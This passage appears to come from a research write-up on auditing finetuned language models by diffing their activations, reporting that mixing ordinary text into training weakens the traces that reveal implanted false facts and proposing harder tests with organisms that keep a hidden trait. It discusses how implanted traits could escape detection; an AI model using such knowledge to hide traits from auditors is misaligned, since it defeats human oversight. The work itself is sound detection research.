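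Mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data gives further support. One ordinary document for every ten finetuning documents was enough to weaken the traces substantially. With equal amounts of ordinary and finetuning documents, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 in any setting. However, mixing also reduced the models' belief in the false facts, most in Llama and considerably less in Qwen and Gemma, so the traces may have faded partly because the models learned less.

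Chat training, which covers many topics and tasks, left little or no trace that the lens could detect. Finetuning vision-language models on a specialised domain left traces that were weaker than those of narrow finetuning but still partly readable. When Minder, Slocum and colleagues compared the finetuned chat model with the base model rather than with the original chat model, the agent could still identify the false facts about as well, even though the difference then included all the effects of chat training.

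Because of these results, success on such organisms is weaker evidence that a method would work on a commercial model. A real developer's training mixture contains many kinds of data, so an unwanted trait might leave no constant bias for the lens to detect. Kassem and colleagues' ten organisms come from the same four kinds of narrow finetuning, and steering with their latents on unrelated prompts produced the same sort of off-topic text about cakes and voters. A more demanding test would mix enough ordinary text into the organisms' training to remove the bias, and check that they still have the trait. If Delta-Crosscoder or a diff-SAE revealed the trait in those organisms and the average difference did not, that would be a strong reason to train a dictionary.
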